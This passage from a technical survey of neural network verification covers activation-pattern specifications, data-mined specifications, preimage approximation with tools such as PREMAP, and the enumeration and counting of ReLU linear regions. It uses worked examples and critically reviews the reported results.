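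The order of removal again affects the resulting pattern and its coverage. Take the pattern "a on, b off, c on, d off" from the running example. If we try to drop the neurons in the order a, b, c, d, the proof still holds without a, b and d, which leaves "c on". The order d, c, b, a leaves "a on, b off". We can't drop another neuron from either pattern without breaking the proof, but "c on" covers every input the network assigns to class 1, while "a on, b off" covers only the wedge.

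Geng and colleagues compare three ways to choose the neurons in the pattern. The exhaustive method, Coarsen, removes each neuron in turn and puts it back if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. It needs one verifier call per neuron, and a neuron it keeps because of a timeout might not be necessary.

The statistical method, StochCoarsen, drops a random group of neurons at once. If the proof still succeeds, it continues from the shorter pattern, and otherwise it draws another group. If a minimal pattern has s neurons and each neuron is kept with probability e^(−1/s), all s are kept together with probability 1/e, about 37%. Since s is unknown in advance, the method adjusts the probability as it goes, dropping more neurons after a success and fewer after a failure. In theory, the number of calls grows in proportion to s times the logarithm of the number of neurons, so the method needs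 fewer calls than the exhaustive one only when s is small.

The third method, OptAdvPrune, uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the network misclassifies them. When an adversarial example disagrees with the class pattern on some neurons, at least one of those neurons has to stay in the pattern, or the pattern would admit the misclassified input and the proof would fail. OptAdvPrune keeps every neuron on which some adversarial example disagrees, and calls the verifier only at the end. It can miss neurons that the proof needs, because attacks find only some of the misclassified inputs. On a small network for diagnosing breast cancer, it kept 43 neurons for one class, including 25 of the 31 that the exhaustive method kept.

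For the digit 0, on the same MNIST network as before, the methods gave these results:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images of a 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

When s is 480, the theoretical formula for StochCoarsen gives more than 751 calls, so the reduction in calls here came from accepting a longer pattern.

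Coverage of nearly 99% would remove most of the objection to NAPs, but it is somewhat unclear what the verifier proved. In the paper, a pattern counts as a specification if it passes either the region check or the ball check, and the MNIST results don't show which one applied. If it was the ball check, a test image can follow the pattern and still not be covered by the proof.

The figures have other problems. The 2022 paper gives 84% coverage for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, while this one gives 70% for the same network and threshold. In the appendix, the exhaustive results for the digits 2 and 7 match those for 0 to the second decimal, those for 3 and 8 match those for 1, and those for 5 and 9 match those for 4, so at most the results for 0, 1, 4 and 6 are usable.

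Geng and colleagues compared balls and patterns on ACAS Xu, using a head-on encounter in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". They measured how much of the region where the network advises "weak left" each specification covers. Balls around three reference points covered 4.23%, and the minimal pattern covered 32.43%.

That comparison changes several things at once, because the final pattern uses data from the whole region rather than three points. Separate patterns learned around the same three points covered 7.64%, and one pattern common to all three covered 10.61%. Learning the pattern from the whole region raised coverage to 26.36%, and dropping unneeded neurons added the last six percentage points.

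Geng and colleagues also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, using the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers. They tested these patterns instead of formally verifying them, because verifiers can't yet handle the query. They took correctly classified images that followed their class's pattern and made 100 adversarial versions of each image with each of two standard attacks. None of the altered images followed the pattern.

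This is encouraging, but the attacks aimed only to change the network's answer. An attacker who knew the pattern could also try to keep the altered image matching it. The patterns cover about 40% of their classes' training images on average, so even if a proof existed, it would not apply to most images.

### Specifications without proofs, and specifications from data

Follow-up work handles larger models by no longer requiring proof. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) replaces on/off patterns with a numerical threshold for each neuron, chosen to separate one class from the rest, and combines the thresholds into logical rules. The paper applies the method to a six-layer language model that classifies the emotion in tweets. On four small benchmarks, the rules agreed with the network on 90% to 93% of the data. *VisionLogic* (2025) also fits thresholds for each class, but in image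 models, and tests the results by removing parts of the image.

*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives the specification from outside the network, using existing algorithms that do the same job. This works only where such an algorithm exists, but the specification carries over to other networks, and an expert can check it against knowledge of the field.

*AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree on labelled inputs, and each leaf is a box that gives a range for every input feature. The output condition is the most common label in the box or, for a numerical output, the range within one standard deviation of the mean. A NAP applies only to the network whose neurons it describes, but an AutoSpec box describes the task, so a verifier can test any network against it. A failure means that the network disagrees with the pattern in the data.

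AutoSpec provides a statistical guarantee that bounds the share of future inputs that will violate a specification. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With 50,000 examples, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus 0.55 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

This accuracy is easy to achieve because Jin and colleagues count every point outside the box as correct. A box that contains 1% of the data still scores 99% if every point inside it is incorrect. The inequality also requires choosing the box before seeing the sample, but AutoSpec measures the error on the same data it used to draw the box.

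Their separate tests on held-out data are more informative. For an intrusion detector with 78 input features, 99.96% of the points inside a box had the predicted label. For predicting network throughput from four earlier readings, the figure was 72%. Human-written specifications for the same throughput task were right 90% of the time but, by the paper's measure, covered only 39% of the data, while AutoSpec's covered almost all of it.

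Jin and colleagues then checked a very small network that predicts throughput against the generated boxes. In one counterexample, the four readings rose steadily and the network predicted a sharp drop, which looks like a real fault. Other violations are harder to judge, since 28% of the real measurements inside the boxes also broke the specification.

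## Computing which inputs lead to a given output

Mined rules and class patterns both start from collected inputs. We can also start from an output condition, such as "the network predicts class 1", and compute its preimage, the set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy it. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this computation backward analysis. It finds the input region, whereas the verifiers described so far work forwards from a region that someone has chosen.

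In the running example, class 1 wins exactly when 0.5a − 0.2b is positive, so its preimage is the set of inputs where x2 is below both x1 and (3/7)x1. This preimage fills three-sevenths of the square from −1 to 1. The region where the mined rule "a on, b off" holds fills a quarter of the square, so the rule covers 7/12 of the preimage, or about 58%.

Computing an exact preimage requires working through every combination of on and off neurons that can occur, and larger networks soon have too many. Kyle Matoba and François Fleuret published an exact method for collision-avoidance networks in 2020. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it on VCAS, a vertical collision-avoidance system whose nine networks have 21 hidden neurons each. It took an hour and 46 minutes on average and returned 131 polytopes (bounded regions with flat sides). It could not handle controllers with 128 hidden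 neurons, and ACAS Xu networks are larger still, with 300 each.

PREMAP, a tool built by Zhang and colleagues, approximates the preimage with either a region that provably lies inside it or one that provably contains it. The method for inner regions comes from an earlier paper, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023).

### Inner and outer regions from linear bounds

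PREMAP starts from a box of inputs, here the square. Within the box, some neurons could be either on or off. If such a neuron's weighted sum s ranges from l to u, two straight lines enclose its output, for any slope α between 0 and 1:

```
α·s  ≤  ReLU(s)  ≤  u(s − l) / (u − l)
```

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. In the square, x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 both run from −2 to 2, so the upper line is s/2 + 1 for both a and b. With α = 1, the lower line is s.

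To bound 0.5a − 0.2b from below, we use the lower line for a and the upper line for b, because b has a minus sign:

```
0.5a − 0.2b  ≥  0.5(x1 − x2) − 0.2(0.5(x1 + x2) + 1)
             =  0.4x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.2
```

The last expression is a lower bound on 0.5a − 0.2b, so the network predicts class 1 wherever it is positive. The inputs with 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 > 0.2 therefore form an inner region, or under-approximation, of the preimage. This region covers a third of the square and 78% of the preimage, which is more than the mined rule covers. It misses some class-1 inputs, such as (0, −0.2), where the lower bound is −0.08 but the true value is 0.1.

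An upper bound gives an outer region, the set of inputs where the bound is positive. This region contains the whole preimage because 0.5a − 0.2b is positive wherever the network predicts class 1, so any upper bound on it is positive there too. In the example, the upper bound with α = 1 is 0.05x1 − 0.45x2 + 0.5. It is positive everywhere in the square except at one corner, so this outer region is not yet useful.

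A network with ten classes has nine such conditions, one for each rival class. Each contributes one linear inequality, and the polytope is the part of the box where all nine hold.

### Splitting where the gap is largest

One polytope is usually a poor approximation, so PREMAP divides the box and computes new bounds in each piece:

1. Compute a polytope for each piece, adjusting the slopes α by gradient descent to make an inner region as large as possible or an outer region as small as possible.
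2. Draw random points in each piece. Count how many lie in the preimage and how many in the polytope, and use the difference to estimate the gap in volume.
3. Split the piece with the largest gap, either by halving the range of one input or by fixing one neuron as on in one part and off in the other.
4. Repeat until the polytopes together reach a target volume or the tool reaches its iteration limit.

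The result is valid at every stage, so a user can stop at any time. The method differs from ordinary branch and bound mainly in its volume target. In ordinary branch and bound, a verifier adjusts the same slopes to improve the bound at the single worst point.

Cutting the square at x1 = 0 raises the inner region's share of the preimage from 78% to 85%. Fixing a neuron can do better, but only if it is the right one:

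| | Inner region ÷ preimage | Outer region ÷ preimage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.78 | 2.33 |
| After fixing a | 0.78 | 1 |
| After fixing b | 1 | 2.33 |

Fixing b removes the only error in the lower bound, so the two parts together make up the exact preimage. Fixing a does not improve the inner region, because the lower line for a already equals its true output wherever the network predicts class 1. For the outer region, the roles of a and b are reversed.

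INVPROP, a method that Suhas Kotha and colleagues published in 2023, uses the output condition to tighten outer regions. In the example, class 1 wins only if 0.5a exceeds 0.2b. Since b is never negative, a must be on, which makes the outer region exact without a split. Zhang and colleagues found INVPROP slightly faster and tighter than PREMAP on a parking task with two inputs. They note that the computation INVPROP needs can grow with the square of the network's depth, whereas PREMAP's use of the output condition requires computation only in proportion to depth. On a controller with 512 hidden neurons, a later version of INVPROP still had an outer region 1.88 times the size of the preimage after six minutes, while PREMAP reached 1.23 times in nine seconds.

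### What a volume can prove

Suppose we want to show that at least 90% of an input region gives output A. The claim is true if an inner region of the preimage fills at least 90% of the input region. An outer region can't prove the claim, because it may include inputs with other outputs, but it can refute the claim if it fills less than 90% of the input region. In the running example, the first inner region proves that at least a third of the square belongs to class 1.

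Zhang and colleagues used this on a VCAS scenario in which the aircraft is climbing, the intruder is below it and descending, and the correct advisory is "clear of conflict". PREMAP took 5.6 seconds to find an inner region filling 90.8% of the scenario. It reached 90.0% in 12 seconds for Cartpole, a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and in just over seven minutes for Lunar Lander, which lands a simulated spacecraft.

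The polytopes are proved, but the percentages are estimated by sampling. Zhang and colleagues' proof that the procedure never accepts a false claim assumes exact volumes, whereas the algorithm compares an estimated volume with the threshold and stops as soon as the estimate is high enough. A result of 90.0% against a threshold of 90% could therefore be slightly too high. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) adds confidence intervals for this reason. With 2,000 samples, the 90% interval was less than one percentage point wide in most of its tests.

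Sampling error matters more when a single counterexample would disprove the claim. In one test, Zhang and colleagues let every pixel of an MNIST image vary by up to 0.04. The verifier α,β-CROWN could not determine whether the label always stayed the same, while PREMAP returned two polytopes in three seconds that covered 100% of the region, up to sampling error. This does not prove robustness, because random samples can easily miss a tiny set of misclassified images.

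These percentages measure volume, not the probability that a real input falls in a region. In the running example, class 1 fills 43% of the square, but if every real input had x2 above 3/7, the network would never predict class 1.

In high dimensions, volume can be misleading even without real data. Raising the allowed change per pixel from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of a 784-pixel region by roughly 10^52, so an inner region could cover 75% of the larger region's volume and still miss every image in the smaller one.

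Björklund and colleagues let users weight the random points by a probability distribution. They used this to test whether networks that predict high income do so at similar rates for men and women. For a network with 15 hidden neurons, they conclude that the difference always exceeds their limit of 15 percentage points. But their average bounds are 51.1% to 53.2% for women and 66.9% to 68.5% for men, so the difference could be as small as 13.7 points. The effective sample size was also only 4% to 7% of the nominal number of samples, because few uniformly drawn points fell where the distribution puts most of its weight. Any result obtained this way also depends on the distribution being right.

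### Networks, coverage and running times

The 2024 paper gives these results for inner regions. The last controller, Dubins Rejoin, steers an aircraft back into formation.

| Task | Inputs that vary | Hidden layers | Polytopes | Share of preimage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (average) | 3 | 1 × 21 | 15 | 91% | 11 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 2 × 64 | 66 | 76% | 31 s |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 97 | 75% | 76 s |
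| Dubins Rejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | 677 | 75% | 590 s |
| MNIST, each pixel ±0.09 | 784 | 6 × 100 | 563 | 75% | 366 s |

PREMAP stops when it reaches its target share, 90% for VCAS and 75% for the rest, so the shares don't show the best it could do. They also depend on sampling, because the exact volume of the larger preimages is unknown.

The 2023 algorithm already used both kinds of split, but it was slower. On the three controllers, a better rule for choosing which input to split halved the average running time. The old rule compared only the volumes after each possible split, which doesn't help early on, when the inner region is often empty. The new rule also uses how close the sampled points come to satisfying the inequalities.

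On MNIST, the improvement came from applying the condition on each fixed neuron to the rest of the network. The 2023 version used this condition only to replace the neuron's two lines with its exact output. The 2024 version also adds it to the bound calculation as a penalty term, which can tighten the final inequalities. Without the penalty term, PREMAP produced 733 polytopes for the ±0.09 task and captured only 17% of the preimage.

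Björklund and colleagues made further changes in PREMAP2, mainly to how it chooses neurons. PREMAP picks the neuron that divides the random points most evenly. In the running example, a and b both cut the square in half, so they tie under this rule, although only b improves the inner region. PREMAP2 instead combines four scores that estimate how much error each neuron's straight-line bounds introduce.

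PREMAP2 also skips slow calculations that, based on the samples, probably wouldn't help. For example, if a piece contains no sampled points from the preimage, PREMAP2 can drop it from an inner region. This is safe because an inner region stays correct when part of it is removed. When Björklund and colleagues switched off one change at a time, the new scores mattered most, followed by these shortcuts. Updating the bounds on other neurons after each split helped only a little. PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a piece has too few left and processes several pieces at once.

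The main test used traffic-sign images in which the pixels in a small patch, from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6, could take any colours. The table shows how often each tool captured 90% of the preimage within ten minutes. ProbSpec is a competing tool that splits only on inputs.

| Network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 × 300 | 50% | 85% | 29% |
| Convolutional | 36% | 70% | 13% |

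The convolutional network is much larger than VCAS, with 28,800 neurons in its first layer alone. However, the patch lets at most 108 of each image's 3,072 input values vary.

The reported gains on controllers are harder to interpret because Björklund and colleagues made both tools split on neurons. Under that restriction, PREMAP captured none of the Dubins Rejoin preimage in ten minutes, while PREMAP2 captured 47%. When PREMAP could split on inputs, it reached 75% on the same task in about three minutes, according to the 2024 paper. For problems with few inputs, the type of split can matter more than the version of the tool.

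### Too many polytopes to read

A small change to the problem can sharply increase the number of polytopes. Zhang and colleagues placed a patch of arbitrary pixels in the corner of an MNIST image. With a 7 × 7 patch, PREMAP produced seven polytopes in six seconds and captured 86% of the preimage. With an 8 × 7 patch, it produced 954 polytopes in 11 minutes and captured 21%.

Outer regions usually need fewer polytopes, but some give little information. If the preimage fills 95% of the box, the box itself is an outer region only 1.05 times as large as the preimage. Björklund and colleagues found that many of their patch problems were trivial in this way, since most patches don't change the prediction.

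Inner and outer regions can be more useful together. Björklund and colleagues used both on a network with two inputs and an extra output for flagging outliers. The network provably classifies every point in the inner region as normal and flags every point outside the outer region, so only the narrow band between them remains undecided. The proof covers how the network classifies a point, but that classification may still be wrong about whether the point is unusual.

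With two inputs, we can draw these regions. The Cartpole result has 66 polytopes, but each is fairly simple, a four-dimensional box with one further inequality. The MNIST result has 563 polytopes, each with nine inequalities over 784 pixel values plus the conditions that separate it from its neighbours. A program can check whether an image belongs to one of them, but nobody could learn what the network does by reading the list.

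Björklund and colleagues make their results easier to read by moving a 4 × 4 patch across a traffic sign and colouring each position by the share of possible patches that leave the prediction unchanged. On a speed-limit sign, the map faintly highlights the area near the digit 5. However, these shares are sampled estimates of the preimage's volume. Running the network on random patches could give similar estimates, so the map does not depend on the proof.

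## Listing every linear region of a network

PREMAP approximates the set of inputs that lead to one chosen output. For a ReLU network, we can also list every region of the input space on which the network is affine, along with each region's affine function, before choosing a property to check. This list describes the network completely, because the regions cover the whole input space and we can compute the exact output for any input by applying its region's function. The list also makes it easier to check properties over many inputs, such as whether class 1 always scores higher than class 2 in some box. We solve one linear program for each region that overlaps the box.

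### The running example in full

The small network has four hidden neurons, so there are 16 conceivable full patterns, but ten of them never occur. Neurons c and d can't both be on, because b would have to be below 2.5a and above 5a, which rules out four patterns. Neuron c must be off when a is off, and d must be off when b is off, which rules out four more. The last two never occur because c must be on when only a is on in the first layer, and d must be on when only b is.

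The other six patterns have regions of positive area. The shares are for the square from −1 to 1, and y2 is always −y1.

| Neurons on | Region | y1 | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | x2 < x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 | 25% | class 1 |
| a, b, c | −x1 < x2 < (3/7)x1 | 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 | 18% | class 1 |
| a, b | (3/7)x1 ≤ x2 ≤ (2/3)x1, x1 > 0 | 0 | 3% | tie |
| a, b, d | (2/3)x1 < x2 < x1 | 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 | 4% | class 2 |
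| b, d | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 > −x1 | −0.1x1 − 0.1x2 | 25% | class 2 |
| none | x1 ≤ x2 ≤ −x1 | 0 | 25% | tie |

Both scores are exactly zero in two of the regions, which together fill 28% of the square. None of the five sample inputs used for mining falls in either region, and nobody had asked about ties. Most software picks the first of several equal scores, so in practice the network would output "class 1" throughout these regions.

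### Six ways to count

The table has six activation regions but only five distinct affine functions, because y1 = 0 in both tie regions. These count as one linear region or two, depending on the definition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions in common use. The table applies them to the running example and to a network with one input and two hidden neurons that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x.

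| Definition | What counts as one region | Running example | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation region | all inputs with the same full pattern | 6 | 3 |
| Proper activation region | the same, but only if it has positive volume | 6 | 2 |
| Convex region | one piece of the smallest division into convex polyhedra with an affine function on each | 6 | 1 |
| Open connected region | a largest possible connected open set with one affine function | 6 | 1 |
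| Closed connected region | the same, but with boundaries included | 5 | 1 |
| Affine region | all inputs with the same affine function, connected or not | 5 | 1 |

The second network has one pattern for positive x, one for negative x and one for x = 0, where both neurons are off. It computes the same linear function under all three patterns, so it has a single linear region. In the running example, the two tie regions touch only at the origin, which connects them if we include boundaries.

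Stargalla and colleagues prove that the counts never increase from one row of the table to the next. They also found published mistakes caused by mixing up the definitions, including a claim that an algorithm counted closed connected regions when it was suited to open ones. Enumeration tools usually list activation regions with positive volume. To get open connected regions from such a list, we merge neighbours that share a full side and have the same affine function.

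### Moving from region to region

One family of algorithms starts in a single region and explores outwards. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, proceed as follows:

1. Run any input through the network and record its full activation pattern.
2. Write out the linear inequalities that define the pattern's region, one per neuron.
3. For each neuron, use a linear program to test whether its inequality forms part of the region's boundary. Loosen that inequality slightly, keep the others, and see whether any point now lies beyond the old limit. If one does, the inequality forms a facet, which is one of the region's flat sides.
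4. Switch that neuron's status to get the pattern of the region across the facet. Add it to the queue if it is new.
5. Repeat until the queue is empty.

The search produces a list of regions and a graph of which ones are neighbours. It solves one linear program per neuron for every region, so the number of regions largely determines how much computation it needs.

Gaines and Bi assume that the neurons' boundaries never coincide, which is true for almost all possible weights. The assumption fails for the running example, where every constant is zero. Suppose the search starts at (1, −1), in the region where a and c are on. On one side of this region, the inequalities for a, c and d share the boundary x1 = x2. Loosening one of them has no effect because the other two still apply, so the search never crosses that line. It reaches four more regions by going round the other way, but meets the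 same problem at the line x1 + x2 = 0. It would therefore stop after five regions and miss the one where every neuron is off, which covers a quarter of the square.

### Cutting layer by layer

Another approach starts with the whole input domain and splits it one neuron at a time. In the running example, the first layer splits the plane into four wedges. The second layer splits the wedge where a and b are both on into three regions and leaves the other three wedges whole, for a total of six regions.

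We can organise the search as a tree in which each level fixes one more neuron as on or off. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, use such a tree to avoid trying every pattern. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (2026) describes a version that solves a linear program at each node and abandons the branch if no input matches the partial pattern. The search returns every pattern that occurs, with its inequalities. Every surviving branch leads to at least one final region, so the amount of computation again grows roughly with the number of regions times the number of neurons.

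*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It finds the first layer's regions by crossing facets, then searches inside each one for the next layer's regions, and so on. Regions inside different parent regions can't overlap, so many processor cores can work in parallel without sharing a list of what they have found. When several neurons in a layer share a boundary, Hyperlyve switches them all together, so it can handle networks like the running example.

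Hyperlyve also replaces most of the linear programs with Quickhull, a standard geometry algorithm that returns a region's facets and corners together. This works well when there are few inputs, but in the worst case Quickhull's running time for m inequalities and p inputs grows like m^⌊p/2⌋. Yarbrough and colleagues expect linear programs to become the better choice as p grows.

### Cutting edges instead of regions

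Neighbouring regions share edges, so a method that handles regions separately finds the same new corner many times. In d dimensions, as many as 2^(d−1) regions can meet at one edge. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, avoids the repetition by storing only corners and edges. For each neuron in turn, the method does the following:

1. Compute the neuron's weighted sum at every corner.
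2. Find the edges whose two ends have sums of opposite sign.
3. Put a new corner on each of these edges at the point where the sum is zero, and split the edge there.
4. Join new corners with an edge if they lie on the same two-dimensional face.

For example, the right edge of the square runs from (1, −1) to (1, 1). Neuron c's weighted sum is 1 at the bottom and −0.4 at the top. The sum changes at a constant rate along the edge, so it reaches zero 1/1.4 of the way up, at (1, 3/7), where the region for class 1 ends.

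The method returns the corners and edges, each labelled with the sign of every neuron. A zero in a label means the corner or edge lies on that neuron's boundary. Replacing a zero with a plus or minus gives the label of a larger face that contains that corner or edge. Repeating this recovers every face and region.

The amount of computation depends on the number of corners and edges. Berzins processed millions of them in seconds on a graphics processor, but describes the method as impractical above eight inputs, even for small networks. The method also assumes that no existing corner lies exactly on a new boundary, which again rules out the running example.

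### Upper bounds and actual counts

A network with n hidden neurons has at most 2^n activation patterns. We can get a tighter bound by considering the number of inputs, d. In d dimensions, n flat boundaries create at most this many pieces:

```
C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,d)
```

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two lines in a plane create at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 pieces. Each later layer can cut every existing region in the same way, so for a deep network we multiply the bounds for all the layers. An ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, has at most about 2 × 10^38 regions by this bound. Counting patterns alone gives a bound of about 2 × 10^90.

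Networks can be designed to have very many linear regions. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025) restates a 2014 construction by Guido Montúfar and colleagues, in which the number of regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. Each layer folds the input space onto itself, so one cut in the next layer appears in every fold.

Ordinary networks have far fewer regions. Berzins summarises earlier findings that the number of regions in randomly initialised and trained networks grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, but exponentially with the number of inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues found 39,835 regions in the domain they searched on an ACAS Xu network.

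Having many inputs can make even a network with few neurons hard to enumerate. Berzins cites a 2018 count by Thiago Serra and colleagues for an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 22 hidden neurons. The count took tens of hours on a server and found on the order of 10^7 regions. That figure must be rounded up, since 22 neurons allow at most 4.2 million activation patterns, but it suggests that a large share of the possible patterns occur.

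Gaines and Bi measured how the number of inputs affects the number of regions in small networks they had trained on synthetic data. Networks with four layers of 16 neurons had an average of 624,000 regions with four inputs and 5.03 million with five. The upper bound for four inputs is 4 × 10^13.

Their single-layer results also let us check the search, because the formula gives the exact number of regions when no boundaries coincide. With 16 neurons and four inputs, the formula and the search both give 2,517. With five inputs, the formula gives 6,885, but the reported average is 6,884.87. At least one search must have missed a region, perhaps because the region was too small for the solver's numerical tolerance.

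### How the regions fit together

The individual regions stay fairly simple as a network grows. Gaines and Bi prove that a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. The proof adds one neuron at a time. Suppose a network has R regions separated by F facets, and a new neuron's boundary consists of r flat pieces that join along s creases. Each piece cuts one region in two and is itself a new facet, while each crease cuts an old facet in two. The new totals are:

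```
regions = R + r
facets  = F + r + s
```

If the claim already holds for the old network, F is at most dR. The same claim applies to the new boundary, which has one dimension fewer, so s is at most (d − 1)r. The new number of facets is therefore at most dR + r + (d − 1)r = d(R + r), which is d times the new number of regions. Each facet separates two regions, so the average number of neighbours is at most 2d.

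They also show that, in a network with ℓ layers of at most m neurons each, we can get from any region to any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ facets, regardless of the number of inputs. This is because each layer can cut each piece of a straight line between the two regions into at most m + 1 smaller pieces. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) uses the same kind of bound and counts regions exactly along random lines, which takes much less computation than listing them all.

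### The complexity of counting

Stargalla and colleagues studied how hard it is to count regions in the worst case. Two of their results concern #P, a class of counting problems that includes counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a list of clauses. A fast method for any #P-hard problem would give fast methods for every problem in #P. In the table, n is the number of inputs, and "last four" refers to the definitions from convex region to affine region.

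| Hidden layers | Problem | Result | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there more than one region? | polynomial time | all six |
| 1 | How many regions are there? | #P-hard | all six |
| 2 or more | Are there more than K regions, for a fixed K? | NP-hard | last four |
| 3 or more | Estimate the number of regions to within a factor smaller than 2^n + 1 | NP-hard | last four |

The results for deeper networks apply to any fixed depth. Approximation is also NP-hard with two hidden layers, although the proven factor is smaller.

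To prove the two-layer result, Stargalla and colleagues build on the 3-SAT encoding shown earlier. They add a final ReLU that sets the output to zero except very close to an assignment that satisfies every clause. If no such assignment exists, the output is zero everywhere and the network has one linear region. If one exists, the output has a small bump around it, so the network has more than one region. Deciding whether a network has more than one region is therefore as hard as deciding whether the clauses have a solution.

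This argument doesn't apply to activation regions, because neurons can switch on and off even when the output stays at zero. A network has more than one activation region of positive volume whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight, and this condition is easy to check.

It follows that checking whether two networks compute the same function is also hard, because two networks are equal exactly when their difference is zero everywhere. Stargalla and colleagues can decide this in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a list of clauses has no solution.

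These results describe the worst case as the network and its number of inputs grow. When the depth and number of inputs are fixed, the bound in the previous subsection is polynomial in the width, which helps explain why enumeration works on small controllers. Stargalla and colleagues suggest designing counting algorithms specifically for trained networks, since these appear to have fewer regions. They don't know whether any finite algorithm can count convex regions.

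### Network sizes and running times

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM, from Vincent and Schwager's *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022), and Relucent, by Gaines and Bi. All three tools return the inequalities for each region. Each run had a one-hour limit.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 1 | 5 × 128 | 236 | 2.7 s | 105 s | 4.6 s |
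| TaxiNet | 2 | 7, of mixed width | 280,217 | timeout | timeout | 78 s |
| Stanford Bunny | 3 | 3 × 16 | 31,168 | 97 s | 72 s | 5.2 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 | 39,835 | 350 s | 1,212 s | 8.0 s |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 2 × 64 | 734 | 3.8 s | 37 s | 4.6 s |
| Rejoin | 8 | 2 × 256 | 6,370,164 | timeout | timeout | 940 s |

The abstract's claim that Hyperlyve is over 150 times faster than competing tools is based on a single comparison, with Relucent on ACAS Xu. RPM was faster on L-Index and Lunar Lander, and Relucent was faster on a small network with six inputs. The runs used a 64-core processor, which suits Hyperlyve's parallel design.

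The Stanford Bunny network represents the shape of a three-dimensional object, and Berzins used region lists for such networks to adjust the shape directly. On larger networks, researchers often list only part of the structure. Gaines and Bi listed the regions of the last three layers of an MNIST network, using five hidden values as input instead of the 784 pixels. They stopped at 8 million regions for two other networks, one that predicts house prices from eight inputs and one that classifies CIFAR-10 images from ten hidden values.

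### Proving that a controlled system settles

Hyperlyve is mainly meant to prove stability. Suppose the state x of a physical system changes at a rate f(x) and the system should come to rest at x = 0. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases as the system moves. V acts like a measure of remaining energy, and finding such a function proves that the system settles.

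Suppose a system's state x changes at the rate −x, and let V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the distance from zero. V has two linear regions. For positive x its slope is 1, so V changes at the rate −x, which is negative. For negative x its slope is −1, so V changes at the rate x, which is also negative. V therefore decreases everywhere except at the rest point, x = 0.

Yarbrough and colleagues train a ReLU network to serve as V, list its regions and check each one. An affine function on a bounded region has its minimum at a corner, so they can test whether V is positive by evaluating it only at the corners. The slope of V is constant within a region, so f is the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition, which they check with branch and bound. If a region fails, they add a counterexample to the training data and retrain V.

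Here the listed regions belong to the network that serves as the proof. The controller can be a separate neural network inside f and doesn't need ReLU neurons.

This let Hyperlyve verify functions that general verifiers could not. For a robot arm with four state variables, it checked a finished V in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and another leading verifier, Vibecheck, timed out after an hour. For a model of an epidemic spreading through ten connected groups, training and checking V took 77 seconds in total, and V had only 107 regions. Vibecheck was slightly faster on the Lorenz system, a standard model with three variables.

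The certificates have two limits. Because of rounding errors, the decrease check leaves out a box extending 10^−6 from the rest point in each direction. The proof also covers V only inside a chosen domain, and a trajectory can leave that domain even while V decreases. In one test system, x1 changes at the rate −x1 + x1x2, and the domain runs from −10 to 10 in both variables. At the corner (10, 10) this rate is 90, so a trajectory starting there leaves the domain immediately. The conditions directly guarantee settling only for starting points inside a level set of V (all points where V is below some value) that fits within the domain.

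### When nobody can read the list

The six-row table explains the small network well. A reader can check every row and notice the ties without knowing to look for them. The ACAS Xu list is just as complete, but at one minute per region it would take 83 eight-hour days to read, and the Rejoin list would take 12 years without a break.

The list can also contain many more numbers than the network itself. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. Describing one of its regions takes 30 numbers for the five output functions and, with about ten facets, another 60 for the boundary. For 39,835 regions, that is roughly 3.6 million numbers.

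The number of inputs also affects how easy the list is to read, as it does with PREMAP's polytopes. We can plot L-Index's 236 regions and map TaxiNet's 280,217, but nobody can picture Lunar Lander's 734 eight-dimensional regions.

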